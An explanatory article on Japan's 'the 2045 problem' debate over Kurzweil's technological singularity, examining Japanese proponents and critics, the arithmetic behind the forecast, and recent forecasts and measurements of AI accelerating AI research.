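# The "2045 problem": Japan's debate over Kurzweil's technological singularity

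## What Japan's "2045 problem" is and how the phrase spread

The 2045 problem (2045年問題) is the Japanese name for the forecast that a technological singularity will arrive around 2045, and for the social questions it raises. A technological singularity is a point after which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that nobody can predict what follows. The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil forecast the 2045 date in 2005. The physicist Matsuda Takuya popularised the Japanese phrase with a paperback of that title, published in January 2013. AI researchers, philosophers, economists and ministries then argued over the forecast, often with different events in mind.

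### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, described the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so quickly and deeply that it alters human life for good. He expects it because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress feeds on itself and therefore grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in each period rather than adding the same amount. He illustrates this with a lake whose lily pads double every few days. For months they cover less than 1 percent of the water, so the owner goes on holiday unworried. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, and he returns to a covered lake and dead fish. Such progress never becomes infinitely fast, and Kurzweil says the curve has no mathematical break, but it would look vertical to people whose minds had not sped up with it.

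Kurzweil set an earlier date, the end of the 2020s, for computers to pass the Turing test. A machine passes if a person questioning it cannot tell its answers from a human's. He chose this date because he expected supercomputers to match the brain's processing power by about 2010, personal computers to match it by about 2020, and scientists to understand the brain's methods well enough to copy them in software by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by a research group that studies AI forecasts, puts the Turing test milestone at 2029. The publisher of Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, gives the same year for human-level intelligence.

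In the questions and answers to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil calls human-level AI "just the precursor" to the singularity. Recursive self-improvement would follow, with each AI designing a better one in ever shorter cycles, until people without technological enhancement could no longer keep up. Kurzweil predicts the singularity for 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times as powerful as all the human intelligence of 2005. He bases the date on a projection of computing power and what AI Impacts describes as a guess at how much computation it takes to disrupt a society.

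Kurzweil expected three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), to bring this about. The genetics revolution would peak in the 2010s and let doctors switch off harmful genes and regrow tissue. Nanotechnology would mature in the 2020s and supply robots the size of blood cells, which would repair the body and link brains to computers. Kurzweil uses "robotics" to mean human-level AI. He describes the outcome as a merger of humans and machines, not a race that computers win. The machine part of people's own intelligence would predominate from the 2030s, and after the singularity there would be no distinction between human and machine.

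### One word for several events

The term "singularity" is older than Kurzweil's book. In mathematics it means a point where a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. Kurzweil traces its use for human history to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s. He also quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than people at every such activity could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote of a "technological singularity" in 1983, and in 1993 described it as a runaway process that people could not hope to control.

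When Japanese writers predict that AI will "surpass humans", they may mean that a single AI will outdo a single person. Hitachi, in an account of "whole-brain architecture" (an attempt to build AI on the plan of the human brain), gives about 2030 for general AI of this kind, close to Kurzweil's earlier date. They may also mean that AI will surpass humanity as a whole. *Wonder and Horror of Coming Technological Singularity and Superintelligence* (Matsuda, 2014) defines the singularity as the point around 2045 when the capability of AI exceeds the intellectual capacity of the whole human race.

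*編集にあたって* ("On Editing This Issue"), by Tsukamoto Masahiko of Kobe University (塚本, 2015), comes closest to the runaway that Good had in mind. Tsukamoto observes that many people have imagined since childhood that computers will one day be smarter than they are. He thinks they may have overlooked the next step, when that intelligence takes over the advance of science and the curve of progress suddenly turns sharply upward. He reserves the word "singularity" for that upturn.

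Other writers leave the choice open. NIRA, a Japanese policy institute, published a paper in 2015 whose author summarised Kurzweil's forecast as AI passing human intelligence "in some sense" (何らかの意味で) in 2045. This vagueness matters because the events may not happen together. If engineers built a program as good as a competent researcher and ran enough copies, the copies' combined output could exceed that of all human researchers without any copy having improved its own design. Self-improvement might also start earlier, in a system that was good at AI research and poor at most other things, or it might stall because each improvement was harder to find than the last. Someone who hears only that AI will surpass humans in 2045 cannot tell what would prove the forecast wrong.

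In *The year 2045, when computers will surpass humankind*, a paper for the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), Matsuda (2014) adds a claim about consciousness. He divides AI into "strong" AI, which is general and conscious, and "weak" AI, which does particular tasks without consciousness. He treats the Turing test as a test of consciousness, so he takes the 2029 milestone to be the year AI becomes conscious. Kurzweil's chapter ties the test to a more modest standard, intelligence that an observer cannot distinguish from a human's. A machine could meet that standard without settling whether it is conscious.

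### How a forecast became a deadline

Japanese readers had access to Kurzweil's ideas well before Matsuda's book. The translation of *The Singularity Is Near* was titled ポスト・ヒューマン誕生 ("The Birth of the Post-Human") and subtitled "When Computers Exceed the Intellect of Humankind". The title contains neither the word "singularity" nor the year 2045. Around the time of the American edition, the public broadcaster NHK planned an interview with Kurzweil for its satellite series 未来への提言 ("Proposals for the Future") and chose Tokuda Hideyuki, a computer scientist at Keio University, to conduct it.

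In *シンギュラリティをめぐる論点* ("Points at Issue over the Singularity"), Tokuda (徳田, 2015) recalls that Kurzweil had no doubt that the pace would not slow, and afterwards wrote the single word "Accelerating" on an autograph card. Tokuda was less sure, since laws and institutions change far more slowly than machines. A book of the interview came out in 2007, but in October 2014 Tsukamoto wrote that the singularity was not well known in Japan, despite a national broadcaster's attention.

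In July 2012, Matsuda introduced Kurzweil to the readers of a science museum's magazine in *技術的特異点* ("Technological Singularity"). He contrasted Kurzweil's "ultra-optimistic" theory with his own worry that the earth could not supply nine or ten billion people with a Japanese or American standard of living. He ended with military drones, which he saw as a dangerous sign. He did not yet use the phrase 2045年問題 or mention the year 2045, and referred only to the middle of the century.

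Half a year later, Matsuda (2013) put the date on the cover of a 223-page pocket paperback for general readers, *2045年問題*, subtitled "The Day Computers Surpass Humankind". Sources differ on the publication year. The National Diet Library catalogues the book under January 2013 and Matsuda's own conference paper also gives 2013, while an article in Dentsu-ho, the online magazine of the advertising company Dentsu, gives 2012. The book may have reached shops in December 2012, before its January imprint date.

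The title follows the pattern of 2000年問題, the "year 2000 problem", which was the fear that programs storing years as two digits would fail when 99 turned to 00. Hiroguchi Masayuki (広口), a consultant at the office-equipment company Ricoh Japan, compared the two in *シンギュラリティとは* ("What Is the Singularity?"), a 2014 article for the Japan Network Security Association. He wrote that the year 2000 had passed almost as if nothing had happened, but that the impact of 2045 would be on a different scale. He asked readers to assume the singularity will happen and to work out how it will affect their company and industry, and how they might soften the effects or profit from them. The association set up a working group on the subject. By June 2015, in *シンギュラリティの最新動向* ("Latest Developments on the Singularity"), Hiroguchi was calling for a "soft landing", a social transition smooth enough to avoid general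 disorder.

The comparison with the Year 2000 problem makes Kurzweil's forecast seem more certain than it is. Programmers in the late 1990s knew the date from the calendar, and they could find and repair the two-digit years in their code. Kurzweil's 2045 is projected from a curve, so the date changes if the curve does, and nobody knows what the equivalent fault would be.

In an interview with Univ. Journal, Matsuda warned that countries that missed the coming revolution would become developing countries, as others had after missing the industrial revolution, and that Japan was far behind in research funding. According to his biographical note there, he founded a discussion group out of a sense of crisis about the 2045 problem, to bring about a singularity from Japan. The phrase thus covered both Hiroguchi's wish that Japan prepare for the singularity and Matsuda's fear that it would happen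 somewhere else.

### Films, television and a sold-out hall

Matsuda explained much of this through films. The opening chapter of his book uses HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an example of strong AI, and *The Terminator* as an example of a revolt by computers. It uses *Ghost in the Shell*, a Japanese science-fiction series about people with artificial bodies, to illustrate the replacement of the human body, and *The Matrix* to illustrate life in a simulation. In his conference paper Matsuda added *Her*, in which a man falls in love with a voice assistant, and judged that something like this would be quite possible within fifteen years. The films make abstract claims easy to picture, but two of them also depict a war between people and machines, which Kurzweil does not predict.

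*Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a dying scientist whose wife uploads his mind to a computer, was due in Japanese cinemas on 28 June 2014. Before its release, Hiroguchi hoped it would make the word "singularity" widely known at once. In October, Tsukamoto found that the idea had become somewhat more popular, but that the filmmakers had put entertainment first and society as a whole was still not taking the matter seriously. Specialists did respond, and Tokuda understood the film to be one of the reasons the Information Processing Society of Japan (IPSJ) published a special issue on the singularity in January 2015.

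In the same month NHK began *NEXT WORLD*, a five-part documentary series about the future. The *Next World* page on TVmaze, a television database, lists an episode on virtual reality and a final one, on 8 February, about hotels in space and mining on Mars. Dentsu-ho's *Technology and Expression* (2016), a conversation with the programme's makers, mentions the 2045 singularity in its first sentence. Viewers of such a series could take 2045 as a date for the future in general, and might remember the year without having met the argument behind it.

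The largest public event was the "Tokyo Singularity Summit", which the Japanese edition of *WIRED* magazine held on 29 September 2015 with the support of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. According to Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), tickets sold out quickly, the organisers added a satellite venue, and more than 600 people came, a record for the magazine in Japan. Matsuda, whose discussion group had inspired the event, presented Kurzweil's timetable as artificial general intelligence (AGI, able to do the full range of human intellectual tasks) by 2029 and superintelligence in 2045. He defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of all humanity.

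Other speakers gave different dates or none at all. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel cited median expert estimates of 2040 for AGI and 2060 for superintelligence, though he expected a shorter gap between them. Saitō Motoaki, who built supercomputers, predicted a "pre-singularity" within the next decade. Dentsu-ho reported in a second instalment that Matsuo Yutaka of the University of Tokyo talked about image recognition and the opportunities it offered Japanese manufacturers.

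A crowd of that size shows that the subject could fill a hall during what Japan calls the third AI boom, the wave of interest that began around 2013 with deep learning (training many-layered neural networks that find the useful features of their data themselves). It is poor evidence that people believed in the singularity, because the 600 had chosen to come and some may have bought tickets out of curiosity, for business reasons, or to hear Matsuo on manufacturing. The reporter, Nitō Fumi of Dentsu, wrote in the introduction to the Dentsu-ho series that few people would have reacted to the number 2045 two years earlier, and that the share had probably risen fast since. Nitō was well placed to judge but had no count to support this guess.

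The 2045 date remained in use after the boom's first years. In the illustrated primer *シンギュラリティ*, Kōzaki Yōji (神崎, 2018) states in the first section's heading that the singularity is coming in 2045. A union catalogue lists 219 libraries that hold the book, a measure of librarians' interest in it and of its availability to readers. The anime series *Ghost in the Shell: SAC_2045* (2020) also has the year in its title, though this does not establish that Kurzweil influenced the choice.

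In November 2024, NHK Shuppan published the Japanese edition of Kurzweil's sequel, *シンギュラリティはより近く* ("The Singularity Is Nearer"), in which he kept both 2029 and 2045 (カーツワイル, 2024). Its title contains the loanword for "singularity", which the title of the earlier translation did not. The publisher evidently expected buyers to recognise the word. Only a survey with separate questions about recognition, meaning and belief could establish how many of them expect a singularity in 2045, and in which of its meanings.

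## The case for 2045: arguments from growth curves

Kurzweil arrived at 2045 by comparing the computing power the world will buy in one year with that of all human brains combined. Because computers improve while brains stay much the same, the ratio keeps rising until it reaches his threshold of a billion.

### Kurzweil's calculation

Kurzweil measures computing power in calculations per second (cps). In the passage from *The Singularity Is Near* that Tsukamoto quotes, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps by the mid-2040s, and the world spends about a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so a year's spending buys 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ cps. *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006), a magazine article on the book's argument, estimates the capacity of a human brain at 10¹⁶ cps, based on models of particular brain regions. Rounding the population up to ten billion gives 10²⁶ cps for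 all human brains combined. Dividing 10³⁵ by 10²⁶ gives the factor of a billion.

The brain estimate looks like the weakest of these numbers. In the *Singularity is Near Epilogue*, Kurzweil gives a range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ calculations per second per brain. If the top of that range is right, his total for humanity is 1,000 times too low. But if computing power doubles every year, it grows by a factor of 1,000 in about ten years (2¹⁰ is 1,024), so the date is delayed only to 2055. Matsuda's 2012 article had the machine-boosted intelligence of mid-century exceeding humanity's by a trillion times instead of a billion. That is also a factor of 1,000 and would add another ten years.

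AI Impacts notes a smaller gap in Kurzweil's calculation, which counts the computers produced in a year rather than all those in use. If production doubles every year and no machines are thrown away, all the computers ever built add up to about twice the latest year's output. Counting them all would make the date one year earlier.

The date is much more sensitive to the doubling time. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, and that the amount doubles about every sixteen months. The scale of his graph of the best hardware up to 2023 ends at 10¹² cps per dollar, so $1,000 bought at most 10¹⁵ cps in that year. Reaching 10²⁶ cps for the same money would take at least 36 more doublings. Reaching it by 2045 would require a doubling about every seven months. At one doubling every sixteen months, it would take 49 years,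 until around 2072. Spending ten times as much money would bring that date forward by only four or five years.

Kurzweil did assume a speed-up of this sort. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s, which is thirty doublings at roughly six months each. In his 2006 article, he describes the growth as exponential "with the rate itself increasing". Yet he calls the line on the 2024 graph roughly straight. Because the graph has a logarithmic scale, a straight line means a constant doubling time, and a shrinking doubling time would bend the line upwards. The hardware record he prints therefore supports steady exponential growth better than it supports the faster growth his date requires.

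Kurzweil's threshold of a billion times the capacity of all human brains is also a choice. He estimates that by the early 2030s each year's new computers will already match all human brains, but he does not call that a singularity because the expansion of intelligence will not yet be profound enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the mid-2040s would qualify and the early 2030s would not, and suggests that a billion might make some sense as an upper bound.

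### Hardware, software and "years of progress"

A computer with the raw power of a brain does nothing intelligent without suitable software. Kurzweil agrees, and calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, arguing that the resolution of scanning tools was doubling every year and that databases of brain data were growing about as fast. AI Impacts objects that he never uses these trends to estimate how many years the software will take, so his argument doesn't show that it will be ready when the hardware is.

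Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed this part of the forecast. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* describes his argument that engineers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 because neuroscience would have to speed up enormously.

Allen may be right about neuroscience, but engineers have since made great progress by building AI from scratch rather than copying brain scans. The systems that Kurzweil cites in 2024 as steps towards human-level AI, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, are large language models, which learn from vast quantities of text. He credits new algorithms and big data for such breakthroughs. His 2029 date for human-level AI could still turn out right, even though the software was developed differently from how he described.

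The law of accelerating returns also covers far more than computers. Kurzweil holds that the overall rate of technological progress doubles every decade. In *Reinventing humanity* he calculates that the twentieth century achieved about twenty years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, and that the twenty-first will achieve about 20,000. The thousandfold difference comes from ten doublings in a century. This claim is much harder to test than one about the price of computation, which can be checked against old catalogues, because there is no unit for a "year of progress". Tokuda observes that Kurzweil's best-known chart persuades visually, by putting the evolution of life, the birth of humankind, farming, printing and the computer on one logarithmic graph. A different choice of events could give a different line.

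### Matsuda's choice between collapse and transcendence

Matsuda accepted Kurzweil's curve and added a second argument, based on limited resources. His 2014 conference paper for JSAI opens with the claim that industrial civilisation depends on fossil fuels and buried minerals, which will run short within decades as China and India grow rich. He dismisses a sustainable society run on renewable energy as a dream, arguing that the universe and human society are both dynamic systems and cannot stand still. He concludes that by the end of the century civilisation will have either fallen back into a new Stone Age or become something superhuman, unless humanity dies out. In his account, the singularity is the border humanity would cross to become superhuman.

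This explains why Matsuda found the subject so urgent, but it does not support the date. A desperate need for a way out does not make one more likely, let alone by 2045. A constantly changing society could also change slowly, or decline without collapsing. The two arguments are also in tension, because Matsuda expects growth in resource use to hit a limit but growth in computing, which needs electricity, metals and factories, to continue.

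His path to the singularity has two stages. Until about 2029, people combine with weak AI, which he calls intelligence amplification. Books were an early form, since they let people store memories outside their heads, and search engines and smartphones are later forms. He expected smart glasses to follow and called 2014 the first year of wearable computing. People would supply the pattern recognition, emotion and intuition that computers lacked. He cites chess as evidence, where a human and a computer together were said to beat either alone. This division of labour was already becoming outdated when he wrote, because deep learning was making computers good at recognising patterns.

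Strong AI comes next. Matsuda imagines it starting like a baby, without knowledge, and learning through a robot body or a simulated one. It would learn the same facts from any teacher, but its sense of beauty, its emotions and above all its values would depend on who raised it, because he thinks values form in conversation with parents. He expects an AI brought up by Westerners to have Christian values and one brought up in China to put China at the centre of the world, to Japan's disadvantage. Japan might therefore need its own strong AI with *Yamato-damashii*, the "Japanese spirit". This worry depends on whether upbringing fixes an AI's values and whether a few foreign systems come to dominate, but not on whether AI is conscious, as Matsuda assumed it would be.

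In Matsuda's account, people lose their jobs well before any of this, in a third wave of technological unemployment after those caused by the Industrial Revolution and the industrial robots of the 1980s. It would reach ordinary office workers as well as lorry and taxi drivers, and he mentions a forecast that half of existing jobs would disappear by the 2030s. New jobs appeared after both earlier waves, but he doubts new jobs will help this time because the change will be too quick for people to retrain, and because a small minority is already keeping the new wealth.

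Matsuda's article for the IPSJ special issue also classifies superintelligences and discusses their political meaning and dangers. He writes that many researchers expect the singularity around 2045, fifteen years before the median estimate for superintelligence that Goertzel cited.

### Saitō's supercomputers and the AGI trigger

Saitō Motoaki tried to build the hardware himself, running a group of companies that designed processors, stacked memory and liquid-immersed supercomputers. In slides for a March 2017 symposium at the Japan Science and Technology Agency, a public research funder, he connects his "pre-singularity" with five problems for supercomputers to solve: energy, food, defence, medicine, and pollution and natural disasters. An AI engine 1,000 times faster than existing ones would find patterns people cannot see and turn them into hypotheses. A supercomputer, also 1,000 times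 faster, would test the hypotheses in simulation, for instance by modelling an entire fusion reactor. Saitō adds that engineers will need the next generation of supercomputers to design the one after it, which is a small, concrete example of Kurzweil's feedback.

Saitō first expected exascale computers, which perform 10¹⁸ operations per second, by 2020, and the pre-singularity about ten years later. In a 2016 interview he moved exascale forward to 2018, thought the pre-singularity quite possible by 2025 and put the singularity at 2030. According to the 2017 slides, his companies could still technically reach exascale during 2018 and were aiming to be first in the world. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, became the first exascale machine on the TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, in May 2022. That was two years later than Saitō had originally forecast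 and four years later than his revised date.

A four-year delay would matter little to a forecast for 2045. Saitō himself raises a more serious difficulty on a slide about the purpose of the next machines. He remarks that running a mouse's brain 100 times faster does not make it more intelligent, and that the ability to do more complex calculations matters more than speed. Exascale computing arrived in 2022, but speed alone could not produce the hypotheses that his machines were supposed to test.

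Yamakawa Hiroshi, Ichise Ryūtarō and Inoue Tomohiro argued in a 2015 article that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will cause the singularity. The article, *汎用人工知能が技術的特異点を巻き起こす* ("Artificial General Intelligence Will Bring About the Technological Singularity"), appeared in the journal of Japan's institute of electronics and communication engineers. On this view, the date of the singularity depends on when somebody builds AGI and how quickly matters develop afterwards, so the year in which $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps no longer has special importance.

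In a 2016 book, the economist Inoue predicted AGI around 2030, close to Kurzweil's date of 2029. His later slides for the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方* ("Work in the Society of 2050"), define AGI as AI that can do most of what an average worker can do with a personal computer. This definition is easier to test than a comparison with all human brains. Yamakawa has become more worried about what comes after AGI. In *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-Brain-Like AI as a Bridge between Superintelligence and Humanity") (山川, 2024), he expects AGI and superintelligence in the near future and fears that people will struggle to keep control of them.

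### Slow laws and the shape of the curve

Tokuda's 2015 article gives examples of laws that lagged behind machines. Engineers had built robots that walked on two legs, but Japan's road traffic law recognised only "vehicles", so anyone who wanted to run a robot on a public road had to fit it with brake lights and indicators. The Italian town of Peccioli had given robots their own lane for a trial. Self-driving cars raised further questions about licences, insurance and software certification. After the earthquake of March 2011, rescuers combined data on maps in ways that went beyond the law on personal information, with good results. More than three years later, nobody had amended the law to allow for the next emergency.

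These examples count most against the part of Kurzweil's forecast that concerns human bodies. Blood-cell-sized robots that connect brains to computers would need clinical trials, official approval and willing patients, and Tokuda doubts that society will readily accept people who are no longer biological. A company that trains a better AI on its own machines faces fewer such delays. Laws could therefore delay Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines by decades but delay machine intelligence much less. Tokuda also prefers planning to extrapolation. He describes "backcasting", in which people first decide what kind of society they want and then work out the steps back to the present.

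In a lecture series on the singularity in JSAI's journal, Nakashima Hideyuki of the University of Tokyo objected to the idea of a singular point. His contribution is titled *AI は加速するが特異点はやって来ない* ("AI Accelerates, but the Singular Point Does Not Come", 中島, 2018). The mathematics of exponential growth supports him. A quantity that doubles every sixteen months is finite on every date, however large it gets, and no date on the curve differs in kind from any other. A true singular point would require the doubling time to keep shrinking fast enough for infinitely many doublings to fit into a finite period. If the first doubling took eight years, the next four, the next two and so on, they would all fit into sixteen years. Kurzweil grants that his curve has no mathematical break, so he can accept all this and keep his date, but he cannot use the curve to show why 2045 should stand out on it.

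Seven years later, Nakashima and Tsuda Ichirō (中島 and 津田, 2025) argued in *AIシステムの進化速度は指数関数を超えている* ("The Speed of AI Systems' Evolution Exceeds the Exponential") that progress is even faster than Kurzweil thinks. They start from Moore's law, the observation that engineers keep packing more components onto a chip. Kurzweil, they say, counts the speed gained from shorter distances between components but overlooks the growth in program size. If engineers make a chip N times as dense without changing its size, it can hold a program N times as large. If each part of the program communicates only with its neighbours, the distance signals travel also shrinks by a factor of the square root of N, and the chip runs faster by the same factor. Nakashima and Tsuda think that the vector calculations behind today's AI are local in this way, and they conclude that overall improvement is an exponential of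 an exponential.

The gains they list produce only ordinary exponential growth. Multiplying N by its square root gives N to the power 1.5. If density doubles every two years, N to the power 1.5 doubles every sixteen months, which is faster but still exponential. The same holds for N squared, N cubed or any other fixed power.

The argument needs another premise, and the only candidate in Nakashima and Tsuda's summary is that a program N times larger can handle *more than* N times as much information. The result depends on how much more. If "information" meant the number of possible patterns, the result would be an exponential of an exponential, because a memory of N bits can hold any of 2 to the power N different patterns. But that number is a poor measure of ability, since one extra bit of memory doubles it and leaves the computer about as capable as before. Nakashima and Tsuda would need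 evidence that useful ability grows exponentially with the size of a program. Even then there would be no singular point, because an exponential of an exponential is also finite on every date. The 2025 argument is therefore consistent with the 2018 title.

### Where the dates stand in late 2026

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil says the world is on schedule for 2045, but the measure has changed. He now writes that by then people will have extended their minds "many millions-fold" by connecting them to computers. A millionfold extension for everyone alive would be a thousandth of the billionfold figure from 2005. At one doubling every sixteen months, even this easier target would not be reached until the late 2050s.

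Forecasters who measure AI's abilities rather than the price of computing predict much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, updated its estimates on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow AI development. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

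These forecasts also rest on growth curves, but the curves track how much AI contributes to AI research. The main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate several trends, and most of the results fall between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods use METR's estimate and others rely on what companies report about themselves. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given such a speed-up by November less than a 4 percent chance.

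Dates like these move often. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast for when AI could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that AI had progressed faster than the public, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events) expected. Superforecasters underestimated it the most. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly.

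AI that beats top experts is closer to Kurzweil's milestone for 2029 than to his singularity, so achieving it in 2027 or 2028 would not by itself refute 2045. It would, however, cast doubt on the sixteen years he leaves between the two. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone can sustain the process. If researchers also need ever more chips, the price of computing will matter again, and so will Kurzweil's sixteen-month doubling time.

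## The case against: how machines learn and what makes a living mind

A quick jump from human-level AI to superintelligence requires AI that can design better AI. Matsuo Yutaka of the University of Tokyo found this hard to imagine in 2015, although he thought deep learning was the kind of breakthrough AI had not seen for fifty years. That year he published a book for general readers, 人工知能は人間を超えるか ("Will AI Surpass Humans?"). Nishigaki Tōru, an information scholar, objected on philosophical grounds that computers lack the autonomy of living things. The mathematician Arai Noriko entered a machine for university entrance examinations and doubted it could ever understand the questions.

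### Machines that find their own features

Matsuo (2017) explained the breakthrough of deep learning in a lecture, using photographs of a cat, a dog and a wolf. A programmer might write a rule that an animal with round eyes is a cat, and that one with narrow eyes is a dog if its ears droop and a wolf if they are pointed. The rule fails on a Siberian husky, a dog with pointed ears. People see at once that the husky looks doglike, but nobody could write down what makes it look that way. Researchers call such distinguishing characteristics features. Image recognition hardly improved while people had to define the features, but with deep learning the computer learns them from examples.

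In slides for a June 2015 seminar at RIETI, a government-funded economic research institute, Matsuo used the autoencoder to show one way this can work. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input exactly. A picture has to pass through a middle layer too small to hold every pixel, so the network can succeed only by finding a compressed description, whose parts are features. In a larger network that Google trained on images from YouTube, the lower layers responded to lines and dots and the upper layers to faces and cats.

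Error rates on a standard image-recognition test fell quickly, according to Matsuo's slides for the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) from early 2016. The best system had an error rate of 25.7 percent in 2011, before deep learning, and 16.4 percent in 2012, with it. By February 2015 the rate was 4.9 percent, slightly better than the 5.1 percent of a human who took the same test.

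Matsuo thought this mattered far beyond photographs, because he saw several old problems of AI as the same problem. In one well-known story, a robot's battery is on a wagon with a bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out to rescue the battery and brings the bomb with it. An improved robot is still considering every consequence of pulling the wagon, including whether the walls will change colour, when the bomb explodes. Another problem concerns the meaning of words. A person who knows horses and stripes can recognise a zebra from the description "striped horse", but a computer that has only the words cannot. In both cases a human programmer had to decide what was worth noticing in the world. If computers could now learn this themselves, Matsuo saw no remaining reason to think AI impossible. The brain works by electrical signals and chemical changes, and he expected a program could do the same processing.

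In his timetable of September 2014, machines would learn to see, then to move, then to understand language, with large-scale learning from text around 2030. He revised it twice in 2015 because progress was so fast, and added later stages, including automatic programming, scientific discovery and, last, consciousness. In the 2017 lecture he said that the timetable had the order mostly right but was far too slow. AI had beaten the top Go players about ten years before the expected date of 2025.

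The order Matsuo predicted has held up less well. He expected machines to learn language as children do, after seeing and handling things. In 2017 he noticed that Google's new translation service had improved greatly without using images. Large language models then learned language mainly from text, while household robots lagged. Matsuo was right that learned features would transform AI, but he misjudged the pace and the route, which is a reason to be cautious about his view of what machines would never do.

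### A successor that is 1 percent better

On 6 February 2015 Matsuo spoke at the first meeting of an MIC study group on the future of information technology. According to the ministry's minutes, he described the singularity as the idea that once an AI can produce another even 1 percent cleverer, the process can repeat without end and the level of intelligence becomes infinite. His RIETI slides illustrate the same idea with the examples of 0.9 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is practically zero, and 1.1 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is practically infinite.

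If each successor is 1 percent more capable than the last, 1,000 steps multiply ability by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. This assumes that the thousandth improvement is as large as the first in percentage terms. If each gain is instead half the previous one (1 percent, then 0.5, then 0.25), the total gain never rises much above 2 percent, however many successors follow. In an intermediate case, where the second gain is half the first, the third is a third of the first, and so on, growth never stops, but 1,000 steps yield only about 8 percent. The speed of growth also depends on how long each step takes, since 1,000 steps take less than three years at a day each but about nineteen years at a week each.

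Matsuo himself raised a different objection, telling the study group that a computer might achieve almost every part of intelligence and still be a long way from redesigning its own program. He wanted people to consider the two separately, and found it hard to imagine computers creating something better than themselves. Humans, for example, have general intelligence but have never designed a better brain.

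But the gap cannot be permanent if AI acquires all human intellectual abilities, because designing machines is one of them, as Good pointed out. Matsuo's doubt therefore depends on one of two claims, both of which researchers can now test. The first is that the "almost every part" that computers achieve does not include research ability. The second is that the improvements shrink too fast to add up to much.

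### AI doing AI research

AI already helps to build its successors. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster with the help of a randomly assigned AI model. Participants still did part of the work themselves, but those with Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6.

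The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model by itself, from a rather vague instruction. It also reported Anthropic's June 2026 statement that no AI had yet designed its own successor without human help, but that this might happen sooner than most institutions were ready for. Anthropic said humans were making less than a tenth of the decisions about the direction of its work.

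Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured the ability to choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. They wrote eight new research problems, on topics such as selecting training data, and allowed 40 hours of computing on a single chip for each attempt. The model being tested only described its experiments, and the same separate AI programmed and ran them in every trial. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem set the standard. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The estimate is rough because there were only eight problems, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4.

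Efficiency here means reaching a given score with less computing time. For the leading models, it has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before. The quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, has doubled about every fifteen months, with no sign of acceleration. In Matsuo's chain of successors, greater efficiency shortens each step but does not by itself increase the gain from each step. Jaffe and Sherburn's results are therefore clearer evidence that the process could speed up than that it could continue without end.

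They also substituted their efficiency figures into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. The probability of a "taste-only singularity", in which AI's improving choice of experiments is enough to keep progress accelerating, rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call the substitution naive because it assumes that the three-month doubling continues and that their problems resemble real research at AI companies. Real research rarely has a quick and reliable score. When they hid the scoring method for four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though four problems are too few to rule out chance.

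None of the classified submissions contained a component new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so this result does not support Matsuo. Under these conditions, people also won by combining and adjusting known methods.

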